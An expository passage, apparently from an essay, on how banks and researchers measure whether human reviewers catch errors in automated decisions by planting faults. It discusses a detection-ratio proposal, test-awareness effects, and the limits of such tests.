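A catch rate depends on which faults someone plants. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the refund defect in nine of 12 attempts. In another task, code meant to merge overlapping classes in a timetable also merged back-to-back classes, and participants fixed that defect in one of 12 attempts. An employer who planted only one of these kinds of fault would judge the same staff good or very bad at catching faults, depending on which kind it was.

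Real errors may be harder to find than any that a tester thinks of. Ghanem proposes a ratio that would reveal this:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{share of the machine's own errors that the reviewer misses}}{\text{share of independently planted errors that the reviewer misses}}$$

If Ines misses 10% of the planted errors but 30% of the program's own, $\rho$ is 3, and her score on planted errors makes her look much better than she is. A value of 1 would mean that the planted errors were a fair substitute. Ghanem predicts that the ratio will be higher when reviewers see the machine's answer before forming their own, because they may adopt its assumptions. To calculate the ratio, the bank has to find the program's own errors some other way, perhaps by having a second team examine a sample of approved files, though that team may overlook some of the same errors.

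Expecting a test also changes what people do. One participant in the programming study learned after the first round that they had failed a task they thought they had done well. They suspected "a trap" and checked more thoroughly from then on. A visible failure may briefly have a similar effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a blatant one, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

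A bank that plants many faults may therefore create some of the alertness it is trying to measure. Adding 50 faulty files to 1,000 files, 20 of which already contain errors, raises the share with errors from 2% to nearly 7%. The added alertness may be welcome, since Ghanem recommends planting faults partly to keep reviewers alert. But if the bank stops planting them, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of the real errors than the test suggested. A reviewer could also become less careful if she assumes that every glaring error is a test and that the bank will intercept it anyway. The planted files must also look like ordinary ones. If all their reference numbers end in 7, Tom can catch the planted errors by reading only files with those numbers. Ghanem advises keeping the test cases confidential and changing them regularly.

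Even a perfect set of planted faults provides ground truth only about whether a person detects and corrects what somebody has already decided is an error. Suppose the bank refuses loans to anyone without a permanent address, and plants a file in which the program has approved a seasonal farm worker who has none. Ines reads the file, sees that he can easily afford the repayments, considers the rule unfair and lets the approval stand. The bank records a miss, although she noticed the conflict with the rule and had a reason for her decision. The test can show that she departed from the rule, but not whether the bank's reasons should outweigh hers or the applicant's.

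Catching errors also does not show that a reviewer accepts responsibility for the ones she misses. Carla might catch 49 of the 50 planted faults and still believe that the program's supplier is responsible for any bad loan that gets through. The log would contain her signature on each approval, but the bank would have to ask her what she thought signing committed her to.
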